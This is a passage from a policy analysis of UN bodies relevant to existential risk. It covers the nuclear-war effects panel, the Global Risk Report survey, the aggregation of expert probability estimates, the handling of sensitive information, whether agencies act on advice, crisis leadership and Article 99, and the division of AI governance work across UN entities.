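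The climate panel's way of expressing uncertainty would be easier to copy. The panel uses fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means at least 66%, and rates its confidence in each finding separately. A team that pooled estimates could require every contributor to give both a probability and a confidence rating. Readers could then tell a 1% estimate based on a century of records from one based on a guess.

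### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly created an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) requires the panel to examine physical effects and social consequences, from the first days to decades later and from the local to the planetary scale. The panel can review existing studies and commission new ones, including models. Members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The Assembly will consider their report in 2027, but the panel's terms of reference do not require any government to approve the text.

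The vote was 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained, and the United States did not vote.

The opponents' stated reasons were mild. *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that the French ambassador thought the panel "would not be able to provide new elements" because everyone already knew the consequences were devastating. The British ambassador made a similar argument. The American ambassador doubted that the findings would help prevent nuclear use, but he did not oppose a discussion in principle and insisted that the work stay unbiased.

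The claim that there is little left to learn is weak. The last UN study dates from 1988, and Nakamitsu (2026) points out in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that it did not consider how even a limited war would spread through a globalised economy. FAO can't work out how many harvests would fail, or where, just from knowing that a war would be devastating.

The panel has taken time to get going. Guterres announced its members on 17 July 2025, almost seven months after the vote, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*, a press release from the UN's disarmament office. They first met that September and chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the panel had formed three working groups:

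- one on blast, fire, radiation and climate
- one on people, ecosystems, agriculture and animal health
- one on economic, social and governance effects, including failures of infrastructure

The groups planned to meet every two or three weeks. A first round of consultations with outside scientists was due in December 2025, and a consultation with governments and civil society followed in New York in April 2026. By then the panel had 20 members, one fewer than the resolution provides for. In November 2026, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from the scientists' disarmament organisation Pugwash, still described the work as under way. If the panel reports on time, the process will have taken about three years.

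The panel has strong formal protections for its independence. The Secretary-General chose the members for their expertise, after nominations from governments and a public call, and the resolution requires them to work free of political influence. But the panel's supporters could undermine its reputation for independence. Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in an April 2026 speech that the panel should not be alarmist, but also that the "true costs" of deterrence and of possessing nuclear weapons must be made clear to everyone. At the April consultation, participants suggested that the findings could support future disarmament negotiations, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). A French or Russian official who wants to dismiss the panel's report could quote Nakamitsu's remark about costs or the participants' suggestion.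 UN officials would help the panel more by not commenting on its conclusions before it reaches them.

Money is another weak point. The resolution encourages voluntary contributions, and Nakamitsu thanked its sponsors, Ireland and New Zealand, for their financial support. This kind of panel is cheap by UN standards. The United Nations estimated that a similar group of up to 25 experts, studying nuclear-weapon-free zones, would need an extra $440,600. But even small sums can be hard to secure. The United Nations reports that its scientific committee on radiation, which has existed since the 1950s, had still not started three evaluations due to begin between 2020 and 2024, and that the committee's representative blamed limited resources.

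The panel's work could be useful for risks other than nuclear war. If it estimates how much food the world would lose for a given reduction in sunlight, planners could apply that estimate to a super-eruption or an asteroid impact, but only if the panel publishes it separately instead of giving a single total for deaths from a particular war. A coordinating team could have asked for this when the panel was designing its report. The UN has since created another panel of individual scientists, on AI, whose 40 members began a three-year term in February 2026, according to IISD. Nobody is responsible for making the two panels' results compatible.

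### The Global Risk Report

The UN's Global Risk Report measures opinion, so it is a poor guide to the size of any risk. But people who study a hazard can use it to find out whether governments share their concerns.

The survey ran from February to May 2024. The United Nations received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, of which 83 came from representatives of member states. The largest groups were risk experts and academics (436 people) and civil society organisations (387). Nearly half of all respondents were in Europe or North America.

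Staff and outside researchers began with more than 100 risks taken from over 40 earlier reports, then reduced them to 28. Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The report combines these ratings into an importance score. Each respondent also rated how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate five randomly assigned risks, so each risk got these ratings from at most about 200 people.

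| Risk | Rank out of 28 | Importance | Preparedness (1–7) | Among the 11 "global vulnerabilities"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 | No |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technology | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
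| Non-state actors (criminal and terrorist groups) | 18 | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven concentration of power | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 | No |

Weapons of mass destruction scored slightly below the average of 4.3 for preparedness across all 28 risks, so confidence in institutions does not explain why nuclear war is missing from the list of 11 vulnerabilities. The published scores don't explain some of the other choices either. Respondents considered criminal and terrorist groups about as important as the concentration of power through technology, and thought institutions were less prepared for these groups, yet only the concentration of power is on the list.

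The categories are also too broad for work on existential risk. Natural hazards include super-eruptions along with ordinary earthquakes and extreme weather, and "space-based event" includes both asteroid impacts and solar flares that damage power grids. Space-based events have the lowest preparedness score, although the asteroid network is one of the UN's better arrangements. Respondents either were thinking of solar flares or had not heard of the network.

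A scale from 1 to 7 also compresses the largest differences. Human extinction can score at most 7 for severity, and a bad recession might score 5. A ranking based on such scores will favour frequent, familiar harms over rare ones that could kill billions.

Survey respondents thought institutions were better at identifying risks (4.7 on average) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 for each). If they are right, another report that lists risks would add less than work on plans and responses. Respondents also named geopolitical tensions as the risk most connected to the others, so a study of shared causes might begin there.

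The United Nations (2024) planned to launch the report before a summit in September 2024, but the United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) came out in July 2025. That was more than a year after the survey closed, which is slow for a survey. The report's independence was also limited. IISD reports that the Secretary-General's senior committees approved the list of risks and his executive office guided the writing. Limited independence matters less for a survey than for a scientific assessment, but an office that depends on member states has reasons to avoid accusing any of them.

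### Choosing between them

| Model | Speed | Independence | Political weight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Five to eight years for a full assessment | Scientists write the text, but governments must agree to the summary | High, because governments have approved the wording | About $4.5 million a year in 2016, plus unpaid work |
| Nuclear-effects panel | About three years from resolution to report | High on paper; no government approves the text | Uncertain, because most nuclear-armed states did not support it | Low; unpaid members, UN staff and donations |
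| Global Risk Report | About 14 months from the end of the survey to publication | Limited; the Secretary-General's office guided it | Modest; it shows what people think | Probably low |

The nuclear-effects panel is the best model for assessing evidence, because governments chose the question and let scientists answer it. States could do the same for existential risk by voting on which questions experts should study and giving up any right to edit the findings. The findings would carry less political weight than if governments approved them line by line, but on nuclear weapons, AI and engineered pathogens, that approval process may produce a text that omits the main issues.

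One proposal is for a permanent Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, which would cover only risks that could cause a global collapse of civilisation or human extinction. One working group would assess particular hazards, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Another would study subjects relevant to all of them, such as forecasting methods, how failures spread between systems, and international cooperation.

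Volunteer experts would write each report in about a year. Each team would have two leaders, one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. A separate review group would choose the expert reviewers and publish their comments anonymously. The panel would publish each report when it was ready, and a summary from each working group every five years. It would set out where experts disagreed and how uncertain they were, rather than aim for consensus.

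Governments would still have a large say. Each country would have one delegate, and 90% of delegates would have to endorse every line of the summary for policymakers. If 193 delegates voted, 20 could block a sentence, compared with one under strict consensus. The choice of topics would also need 90% support, which could be difficult to get. In the vote on the nuclear-effects panel, 98% of the votes for and against were in favour, but support falls to 81% if abstentions are counted, too low for the topic to have been approved.

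The proposed panel would rely entirely on published research, which keeps costs down and means that it never has to judge its own experiments. But the largest gaps are in subjects few people have studied, such as how a pandemic during a harvest failure would affect food supplies. A panel that can only review the literature could report the gap but would then have to wait for someone else to fill it. The nuclear-effects panel's power to commission studies is better suited to the subject.

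Some critics also worry that a large international panel would make these risks as politically divisive as climate change. Supporters reply that the climate panel did not cause that division and has made the basic science harder to deny. Both may be right about climate, but a body that needs support from many governments has little to gain from a prominent launch. Nobody appears to be setting up the proposed panel, and it would be too big a first step for a small hosted team anyway. The team could instead commission short reviews of consequences that several risks share, starting with food, and use existing panels' results for everything else.

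### Combining estimates

When experts give different answers to the same question, somebody has to decide how to combine them. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) outlines the usual methods. The simplest is to take the median. Others give more weight to people with better track records, guide experts through a structured discussion, or let participants bet on outcomes in a prediction market.

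In forecasting tournaments, organisers score people's predictions, identify the best forecasters and put them in teams. Yang and Sandberg report that such methods have produced short- and medium-term forecasts that were consistently better than those of individual experts. This is good evidence that the methods work for questions that resolve within a few years, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of extinction this century, because no forecaster has a record on such questions and nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction. Prediction markets have the same problem, since a bet on extinction could never pay out.

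When people discuss a risk, they may learn from one another's reasons, but they may also copy the most confident person and lose the independent judgement that made their estimates useful. Experiments have found both effects and, in Yang and Sandberg's summary, groups usually do badly when most members blindly follow others. A team could guard against this by collecting private estimates before and after any discussion and publishing both sets. If the later estimates are closer together, the written reasons should show whether people learned something or merely conformed.

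How estimates are averaged can matter as much as which experts provide them. If three experts put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3, or 3.7%.

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so the three estimates become odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. Their product is about 0.00000112, and its cube root is 0.0104. Converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.0104 / 1.0104, or about 1.0%. The two methods' results differ by a factor of more than three.

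The next table shows what happens when one specialist changes their mind.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 2.1% | 1% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 1% |

The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean, and a very low one barely affects it. Very high and very low estimates both affect the geometric mean, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. The median stays the same however extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

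The right average depends on why the specialists disagree. If they hold three rival theories, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct, the arithmetic mean gives the right overall probability. If they are all looking at the same evidence and making errors that multiply or divide the true odds, the geometric mean makes more sense. With existential risks, people often can't tell which case applies. The three specialists might also have relied on the same paper, in which case they should count as something closer to one opinion.

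A single official figure would hide all of this. Journalists and ministers would repeat "the UN's estimate" of 3.7% or 1.0% without its definition or time period, even though the underlying estimates differed by a factor of 100. If governments had to approve the number, they would bargain over it.

Officials have to settle on a single budget, but they can often do so from a range of estimates, because they only need to know whether the risk is large enough to justify a particular measure. If a plan for emergency food production would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.05%, it is justified on all three specialists' estimates, and their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The decision does depend on who is right if a measure is worthwhile only above 2%, and in that case more research into their disagreement would be worth funding.

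The team should therefore publish every estimate with the exact question asked, and show results for hazard specialists and general forecasters separately. It should also publish the main reasons on each side and the evidence that would change people's minds. Anyone who needs an average can then calculate one and explain their choice of method.

### Dangerous and secret information

Some knowledge about existential risk would help anyone trying to cause a catastrophe. A study of how to make a virus spread more easily is the obvious example, but an assessment of which countermeasures would fail against an engineered pathogen could be almost as useful to an attacker. A report that pools scattered findings and explains how they fit together can also create a danger that none of its sources posed.

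States withhold information for other reasons too. They keep nuclear targets secret, and some would rather not admit how small their food or vaccine reserves are. The nuclear-effects panel can ask governments for data but can't demand it, and several of the governments with the most relevant data declined to vote for the panel. It will probably have to rely on public estimates of arsenals and likely targets.

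A workable system could divide information into three tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Conclusions, ranges of estimates, definitions and reasons for disagreement | Everyone |
| Restricted | Details that planners need but attackers could use, such as weak points in a response plan | Named people in the agencies concerned, under agreed rules |
| Held by the owner | State secrets, and technical details of weapons or pathogens | Only the state or agency that already has it |

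For the most sensitive tier, the team would ask questions about the data without seeing it. For example, it could ask a health ministry whether its vaccine reserve would last six months without asking where the reserve is. A small team inside UNDRR is unlikely to have the security to protect state secrets, and governments would be more willing to answer if the team never held any. However, the team would have to trust the answers or find another way to check them.

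Information should be open unless someone can explain how publishing it would help an attacker. Without this rule, governments would use the restricted tier to hide things that merely embarrass them. Authors are poor judges of how dangerous their own work is, so a specialist from outside the team should review each doubtful case before publication. Each restriction should have a review date, because some details stop being useful to an attacker once a weakness has been fixed.

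Secrecy also makes findings harder to trust. A government that dislikes a conclusion can reasonably object if only the team can examine the evidence behind it. The team should mark any published conclusion that depends on closed information and state what the open evidence alone supports.

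## Giving advice that other bodies act on

Suppose the team publishes a study of the effects of losing a third of the world's harvest, and recommends that FAO write an emergency plan. FAO's managers can agree with the study and still do nothing, because the team can't give them orders. Uptake is how much the bodies that receive advice change what they do because of it. It depends partly on the quality of the advice, but also on who hears it, when, and what consequences they face for ignoring it.

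### Six tools, from weak to strong

| Tool | How it makes advice count | Who has to agree | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Governments and journalists can ask agencies why they have not acted | The host agency | The people who read the study have no say over the agency |
| A named contact in each agency | One official takes the advice to the right managers | The head of each agency | The job goes to someone junior who already has another one |
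| A seat on the Chief Executives Board's committees | The team hears about joint plans while officials can still change them | The committees and, in practice, the agency heads | One reluctant agency waters down the plan |
| A right to place items on agendas | Members have to discuss the subject | The body that owns the agenda | Members discuss it briefly and move on |
| A duty to act or explain | Agencies must adopt a recommendation or give written reasons for refusing | The Secretary-General for his own departments; its governing body or head for each agency | Agencies send the same empty reply every time |
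| A say over pooled money | An agency that takes on a neglected task can get paid for it | Donors and the fund's steering committee | Agencies propose whatever the fund likes, or the fund runs out |

The first three tools get the advice to the right person in time. The other three make the advice harder to ignore, so agencies have more reason to refuse those tools.

A duty to act on the team's advice or explain why not is probably the best compromise, because the agency keeps the decision and the team still gets an answer. The Secretary-General alone could impose it on the Secretariat's departments. Binding the 15 specialised agencies permanently would take up to 15 separate agreements, but an agency head could promise by letter to answer recommendations within, say, 90 days. A useful reply would name the official who decided, give the reason, and state what would change the decision. The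 UN's internal auditors already publish which of their recommendations offices have carried out. Their record for the counter-terrorism office shows that publicity does not force anyone to act, but member states can use the published information to decide what to ask about.

Money is the strongest of the six, as the influenza fund showed, but if the team decided who got paid, agencies would treat it as a donor and be less frank about the gaps in their plans. The team could instead draft the criteria, comment on proposals, and let a steering committee vote on funding.

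### The Peacebuilding Commission

The UN's Peacebuilding Commission has spent twenty years trying to get a more powerful body to listen to its advice. States created it in 2005, along with a support office and a fund, to help countries avoid returning to war. It is a committee of 31 states that advises the Security Council, the General Assembly and ECOSOC.

The Global Observatory's *Two Decades and Four Reviews Later* (2025) explains that the Commission advises the Council at the Council's request. For years, the Council seldom asked for anything new. Before the Commission took up the Sahel, the Council had last sought its help with a new situation in 2010, over Liberia, according to *In Hindsight* (2020) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

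Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2017) says that Council members, especially the five permanent members, doubted the Commission's ability to advise on conflicts and thought its meetings repeated what the Secretariat had already told them. The Commission's supporters replied that the Council was not receptive. More recently, De Coning, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), has shared the members' doubts about the Commission's advice, which he thinks contains no new information or analysis that would be useful to the bodies that receive it.

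The volume of advice has grown. GPPAC (2022), a civil society network for conflict prevention, counted nine occasions in 2021 on which the Commission advised the Council. The Commission's annual report, published by the United Nations (2024), lists 16 submissions to the Council and 49 outcome documents of all kinds. It treats the increase as a sign of the Council's interest, but the Commission may just have been writing more. These figures don't measure whether the Council changed any peacekeeping mandates as a result.

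The UN Peacebuilding Commission reported that it had made its advice shorter, more strategic and more timely in 2023. Timing probably matters most, since the Security Council renews mandates on dates known in advance. Security Council Report recommends that the Commission consult people in the months before a Council session and visit the country before the meeting, so that its recommendations are ready when members start to draft. Germany, while a member of both bodies, served as the Council's informal coordinator with the Commission and held periodic meetings to take stock of the advice (Heusgen, 2020, *The advisory role of the Peacebuilding Commission to the Security Council*).

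States could have given the Commission stronger tools in the review they completed in November 2025. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2025), a Swedish foundation that works on the UN, had called for a more structured link between the Commission's advice and the Council's decisions, so that the advice would influence mandates and funding. Negotiators considered two provisions of this kind: the Commission would map the Council's agenda every year to arrange consultations early, and the Council would make specific requests whenever it wanted advice. According to the Global Observatory's *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Review of the UN Peacebuilding Architecture* (2025), negotiators removed both after some states objected to anything that seemed to undermine the Council's authority.

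The final provisions are much softer. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2805 (2025)* (2025), the Council "encourages" more specific requests and early consultations, and says it "may consider" various formats when it seeks advice. It also asks the Commission to follow up and assess the results of its own work. The Commission got an annual "peacebuilding week" to raise awareness and held the first in 2026, according to the Global Observatory's *UN Peacebuilding Week* (2026). States thus agreed to publicity, the weakest tool, and refused anything close to a right over the agenda.

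The Commission has little say over money either. In 2023 the General Assembly approved $50 million in assessed contributions for the Peacebuilding Fund, but the 2025 resolution only encourages the Commission to keep up a dialogue with the Fund. The resolution uses the phrase "within existing resources" ten times, and the support office had already lost staff to budget cuts.

The Commission is an imperfect comparison, because its members are governments and have to negotiate their advice before they send it. A small team of staff could write faster and more bluntly. It would still face the objection that the permanent members raised, and to answer it, the team would have to send other bodies something they could not have written themselves. FAO, for example, may well need an outside team to explain how a nuclear war and a super-eruption would produce the same kind of crop failure, though it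 does not need one to explain crop failure itself. The team would also have to deliver the study before FAO drafts its next budget, so that the budget can still include a recommendation.

### Two scientific advisory boards

The UN has had two Scientific Advisory Boards. Guterres inherited the first, which had 26 members, from his predecessor when he took office in January 2017. Research Professional News (2017) reported that his office was quietly closing it after almost a year of uncertainty. His spokesman said he would explore a new panel that reflected his own priorities.

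The Secretary-General created the second board in August 2023. Under its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), it advises him and his senior managers, a narrower audience than the Peacebuilding Commission's. Eight of its 15 members come from outside the UN. According to United Nations University, the members include the chief scientists of FAO, UNEP, UNESCO, WHO and the World Meteorological Organization, so the board has a senior contact in five agencies that matter for existential risk.

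The board works mainly through short briefs. Recent subjects include solar geoengineering, synthetic biology and ways to verify what frontier AI developers are doing. The United Nations' *Publications* page lists a brief on AI deception from March 2026. The board also briefed Guterres in person on neurotechnology and synthetic biology, and presented its survey of emerging science to his senior management group.

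This is good access for a small programme. The United Nations' *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026) gives an approved budget of $2.14 million, with $1 million from an Italian foundation, Compagnia di San Paolo, and $200,000 from Quebec's research fund. The staff listed sustainable funding and getting the members together regularly among their main challenges.

The programme measures its success almost entirely by output. In 2025 it finished nine briefs against a target of six, and made 26 connections between scientific institutions and UN country teams against a target of 24. It did worse on coordination, since it planned four meetings with the UN's chief scientists and appears to have held one. The report states that UN leaders used the board's work to inform their decisions, but does not name a decision that changed. Readers can't tell whether the nine briefs did more good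 than six would have.

The larger weakness is that the board depends on one person, the Secretary-General. A new Secretary-General is due to take office in January 2027, and the board's programme runs only to the end of that year. If the successor has different priorities, the second board could end as the first did. A team on existential risk should therefore not depend on the Secretary-General's personal interest to exist, however useful that interest would be. While the board lasts, the team could still suggest subjects for its briefs and use the five chief scientists as contacts, and this would cost almost nothing.

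### Speaking for future generations

People who haven't been born can't complain when an agency ignores advice given on their behalf. Reformers have long wanted someone at the UN to complain for them. United Nations University traces the idea to the Brundtland Commission's 1987 report on sustainable development. Negotiators considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations before the Rio+20 summit in 2012 but left the post out of the final agreement.

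Guterres revived the idea in *Our Common Agenda*, proposing a Special Envoy. According to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, the envoy would represent people expected to be born over the coming century and examine other ways to give them a voice.

At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to their main agreement, the Pact for the Future. They "took note" of the proposed envoy, wording that committed them to nothing. In October Guy Ryder, the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, said Guterres intended to make the appointment "in the coming weeks". *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that staff completed the terms of reference and a budget proposal, but in June 2025 the states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed 2026 budget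 left it out. The UN's tracker, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of UN80 and a shortage of money.

The proposal for an envoy faced political obstacles as well as financial ones. WFM Canada campaigns for the post, and its paper *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* argues that governments resist giving real authority to an envoy who might oversee their policies. It adds that an envoy without authority could be merely symbolic. Together, these points suggest that fewer governments would agree to pay for an envoy with enough authority to be useful.

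The cheaper parts of the plan have done better. The Secretary-General's office was to set up a network of contacts for future generations across UN entities, with a first meeting planned for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands convened a group of supportive states. The Declaration also includes a decision to hold a high-level review in 2028, and a decision is much firmer than taking note. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks this less visible work may prove as important as the envoy. That is plausible but unproven, because a contact who already has a full-time job can easily neglect the subject. She also points out that the European Commission had a strategy, a responsible commissioner and a planned progress report within eighteen months of the Declaration. The Commission controls its own staff and agenda, so it needed far less consent than Guterres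 did.

Guterres announced a post before states had agreed to pay for it, so a budget committee could stop it without voting against future generations. The existential risk team should secure its few salaries first and seek a prominent title later, if ever.

### Who takes charge in a crisis

A team that advises on existential risk shouldn't try to run the response to a crisis, even if its earlier advice was useful. A handful of staff can't direct vaccine deliveries or food convoys. If agencies expected the team to take command, they would also have a reason to leave the planning to it, which would again displace responsibility.

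The team should therefore do most of its work before a crisis. It can find out which agency would lead in each scenario, get the agencies to confirm this in writing, and help them rehearse. Once a crisis starts, the team should give its plans and contact lists to the lead agency, answer questions, and keep a record for the review afterwards.

Guterres has tried to settle in advance who would convene everyone. His proposed Emergency Platform was for a "complex global shock", meaning an event that severely disrupts life for a significant share of the world's population and spreads harm from one sector to others. He gave Covid-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as examples. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) presents the Platform as a set of protocols that the Secretary-General could activate, rather than a standing body. It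 would have worked roughly as follows:

1. The Secretary-General consults the president of the General Assembly, the affected states and regions, the relevant agencies and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council.
2. He weighs how severe, widespread and complex the shock is, and whether an existing mechanism could handle it.
3. If he activates the Platform, agencies lend staff from a list agreed in advance, and those staff form a task team.
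4. Governments, agencies, companies and others make specific commitments, and he reports on progress to the General Assembly.
5. The Platform ends after a fixed period unless he extends it.

Agencies in the Platform would have had to "cooperate with and report to the Secretary-General" while staying fully accountable to their own governing bodies. The same tension limits the Chief Executives Board, and an emergency would make it worse. If Guterres had wanted WHO to send vaccines to one region and WHO's members had preferred another, the protocols would not have settled whose preference prevailed.

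States disliked the proposal for other reasons. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) lists the authority to trigger the Platform, the resources for it, and the poor state of international cooperation as continuing problems. Häring's *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency* attacks the plan and quotes the third revision of the Pact, in which states would have asked the Secretary-General to present protocols for their consideration. That was already a retreat from the standing authority the Secretary-General had requested.

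The final Pact is weaker still and omits the Platform. In its *Action 54(a)*, member states ask Secretary-General António Guterres to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks, within existing authorities and in consultation with states, without duplicating other bodies' work. An internal task team then mapped the existing mechanisms and wrote a short paper by mid-2025. Consultations with states were due in the last quarter of that year, but the UN's tracker still listed them as the next step in January 2026. Guterres has promised to finalise procedures, but no agreed protocols appear to have followed.

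The loss is smaller than it looks because Guterres can already bring people together without the Platform. In April 2022 he convened a crisis group on food, energy and finance, and the General Assembly welcomed it a month later. He lacks the preparation to do this quickly, above all the list of staff and the signed agreements to lend them. A small team could help agencies prepare both now, within existing authorities, and so keep the most practical part of the proposal.

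### From a warning to the Security Council

When a warning needs more than an agency's attention, the Secretary-General can take it to the Security Council under Article 99 of the UN Charter, which covers any matter that in his opinion "may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". Only he can invoke the article, so a team that saw signs of an engineered pandemic would first have to persuade him. It therefore needs direct access to his office, even if it is part of UNDRR.

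If the UN Secretary-General invokes Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Security Council's rules oblige its president to call a meeting. The article's wording is broad enough to cover more than war, since the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security in 2014. An approaching asteroid could probably qualify too.

Getting the Security Council to meet is much easier than getting it to make a decision. Any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive resolution, though none can veto a procedural vote. Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza in December 2023. Two days later, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for a draft resolution demanding a humanitarian ceasefire, but the United States vetoed it.

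The Security Council veto is a particular problem for existential risk because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and several lead in AI or biotechnology. A warning about these technologies could easily concern the conduct of a state that can block the response. The General Assembly now normally debates a veto within ten working days and invites the state that cast it to speak, which resembles an act-or-explain rule. The Assembly can then recommend action but can't compel it.

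Article 99 is therefore best for a sudden danger that the permanent members share, such as an asteroid or a new pathogen of unknown origin. If a Secretary-General used it often for slower dangers, people would soon stop treating it as an alarm.

### Measuring uptake

The Peacebuilding Commission and the Scientific Advisory Board count the submissions and briefs they produce, which doesn't show whether anyone acted on them. An evaluator of the new team would have to check other organisations' files to see whether they acted on its advice.

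| Measure | What the evaluator checks | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work plans | Whether an agency added, changed or dropped a task after the advice | The agency had already planned the change |
| Budgets and posts | Whether money or staff time moved to the task | An old post gets a new label |
| Exercises | Whether the agency rehearsed the scenario and corrected the faults it found | The agency picks an easy scenario |
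| Agreements | Whether agencies have settled who leads and who lends staff | Nobody has tested the agreement |
| Written replies | How many recommendations got a specific answer on time | Polite replies that commit to nothing |

Exercises are the most informative of these, because they show whether people can do what the plan requires. The Global Priorities Project distinguishes three kinds. In a table-top exercise, officials talk through what they would do. In a functional exercise, they carry out some of the actions, usually to test how organisations work together. A full-scale exercise deploys people and equipment. An agency that moves from table-top to functional exercises within two years has probably taken the advice seriously. The evaluator should also check whether the agency revised its plan after each exercise, since many of the authorities that tested their influenza plans never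 revised them.

Measuring the uptake of advice from agencies' work plans requires a baseline. Suppose the team makes 20 recommendations and agencies carry out 12 of them, an apparent uptake of 60%. If five of the 12 were already in draft plans before the team wrote anything, only 15 recommendations asked for something new, and agencies adopted seven of those, or 47%. The evaluator therefore has to collect the draft plans before the advice goes out. Checking again after three years would also help show whether the adopted tasks survived budget cuts.

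Someone outside the team should count how many of its recommendations agencies adopt. The Council asked the Peacebuilding Commission to assess its own results, and few organisations grade themselves harshly. The evaluator should also read the recommendations, because a team judged only on uptake could score well by telling agencies to do what they find easy. A team whose advice is never rejected is probably asking for too little, but if FAO rejects a costly plan and gives good reasons, the advice may have been wrong.

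## Artificial intelligence as a test case

AI is a good test of shared responsibility because no UN agency was in charge of it when governments began to worry about it. WHO, by contrast, had worked on disease for decades before anyone asked it about engineered pathogens. Several agencies each took up the part of AI nearest to their existing work, and the General Assembly later added a scientific panel and an annual meeting. By late 2026 the UN had many bodies working on AI, but none clearly had the job of receiving a warning about a dangerous system and making sure somebody acted on it.

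### Who does what

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes how the older UN bodies divide the work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the China-based World Internet Conference. The table adds the newer bodies and the disarmament forums.

| Body | Work on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Technical standards, an annual summit, a commission of leaders and executives | Much of its effort goes to access and connectivity |
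| UNESCO | A recommendation on AI ethics and tools for countries to assess themselves | The recommendation does not bind states |
| Human Rights Council | Privacy and digital rights | Covers one kind of harm |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Follows up the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology; coordinates the Panel's secretariat | Cannot direct the agencies |
| Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Brings agencies together and supports the Panel and the Dialogue | Works within its members' mandates |
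| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assesses the evidence | Makes no recommendations; excludes military AI |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Gathers governments and others for up to two days a year | Produces a summary, not an agreement |
| Disarmament forums | Military uses, above all autonomous weapons | Civilian models are mostly outside their work |

These bodies already overlap. In July 2025 the ITU held an AI Governance Dialogue organised with 53 UN entities, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). Less than seven weeks later the General Assembly created a separate dialogue on the same subject. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the ITU offered its own summary as an input to the new dialogue. The Assembly's dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. On 8 July the ITU held the first meeting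 of its new AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include presidents and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Lack of interest has therefore not led agencies to neglect AI, since a subject this popular attracts them, as counter-terrorism did.

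But the agencies' members mostly want something other than protection from extreme risks. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the Assembly's dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The ITU's commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is a worthwhile aim and one to be expected from an agency that answers to governments.

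### The Panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot join, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research, write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and write briefs on particular subjects when they see a need.

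The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain. In a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025), the preamble attached that phrase to the Global Digital Compact, while the final preamble applies it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The same model can find software flaws for a hospital or for an army, and the resolution does not define "non-military", so the Panel will often have to decide for itself what the term covers.

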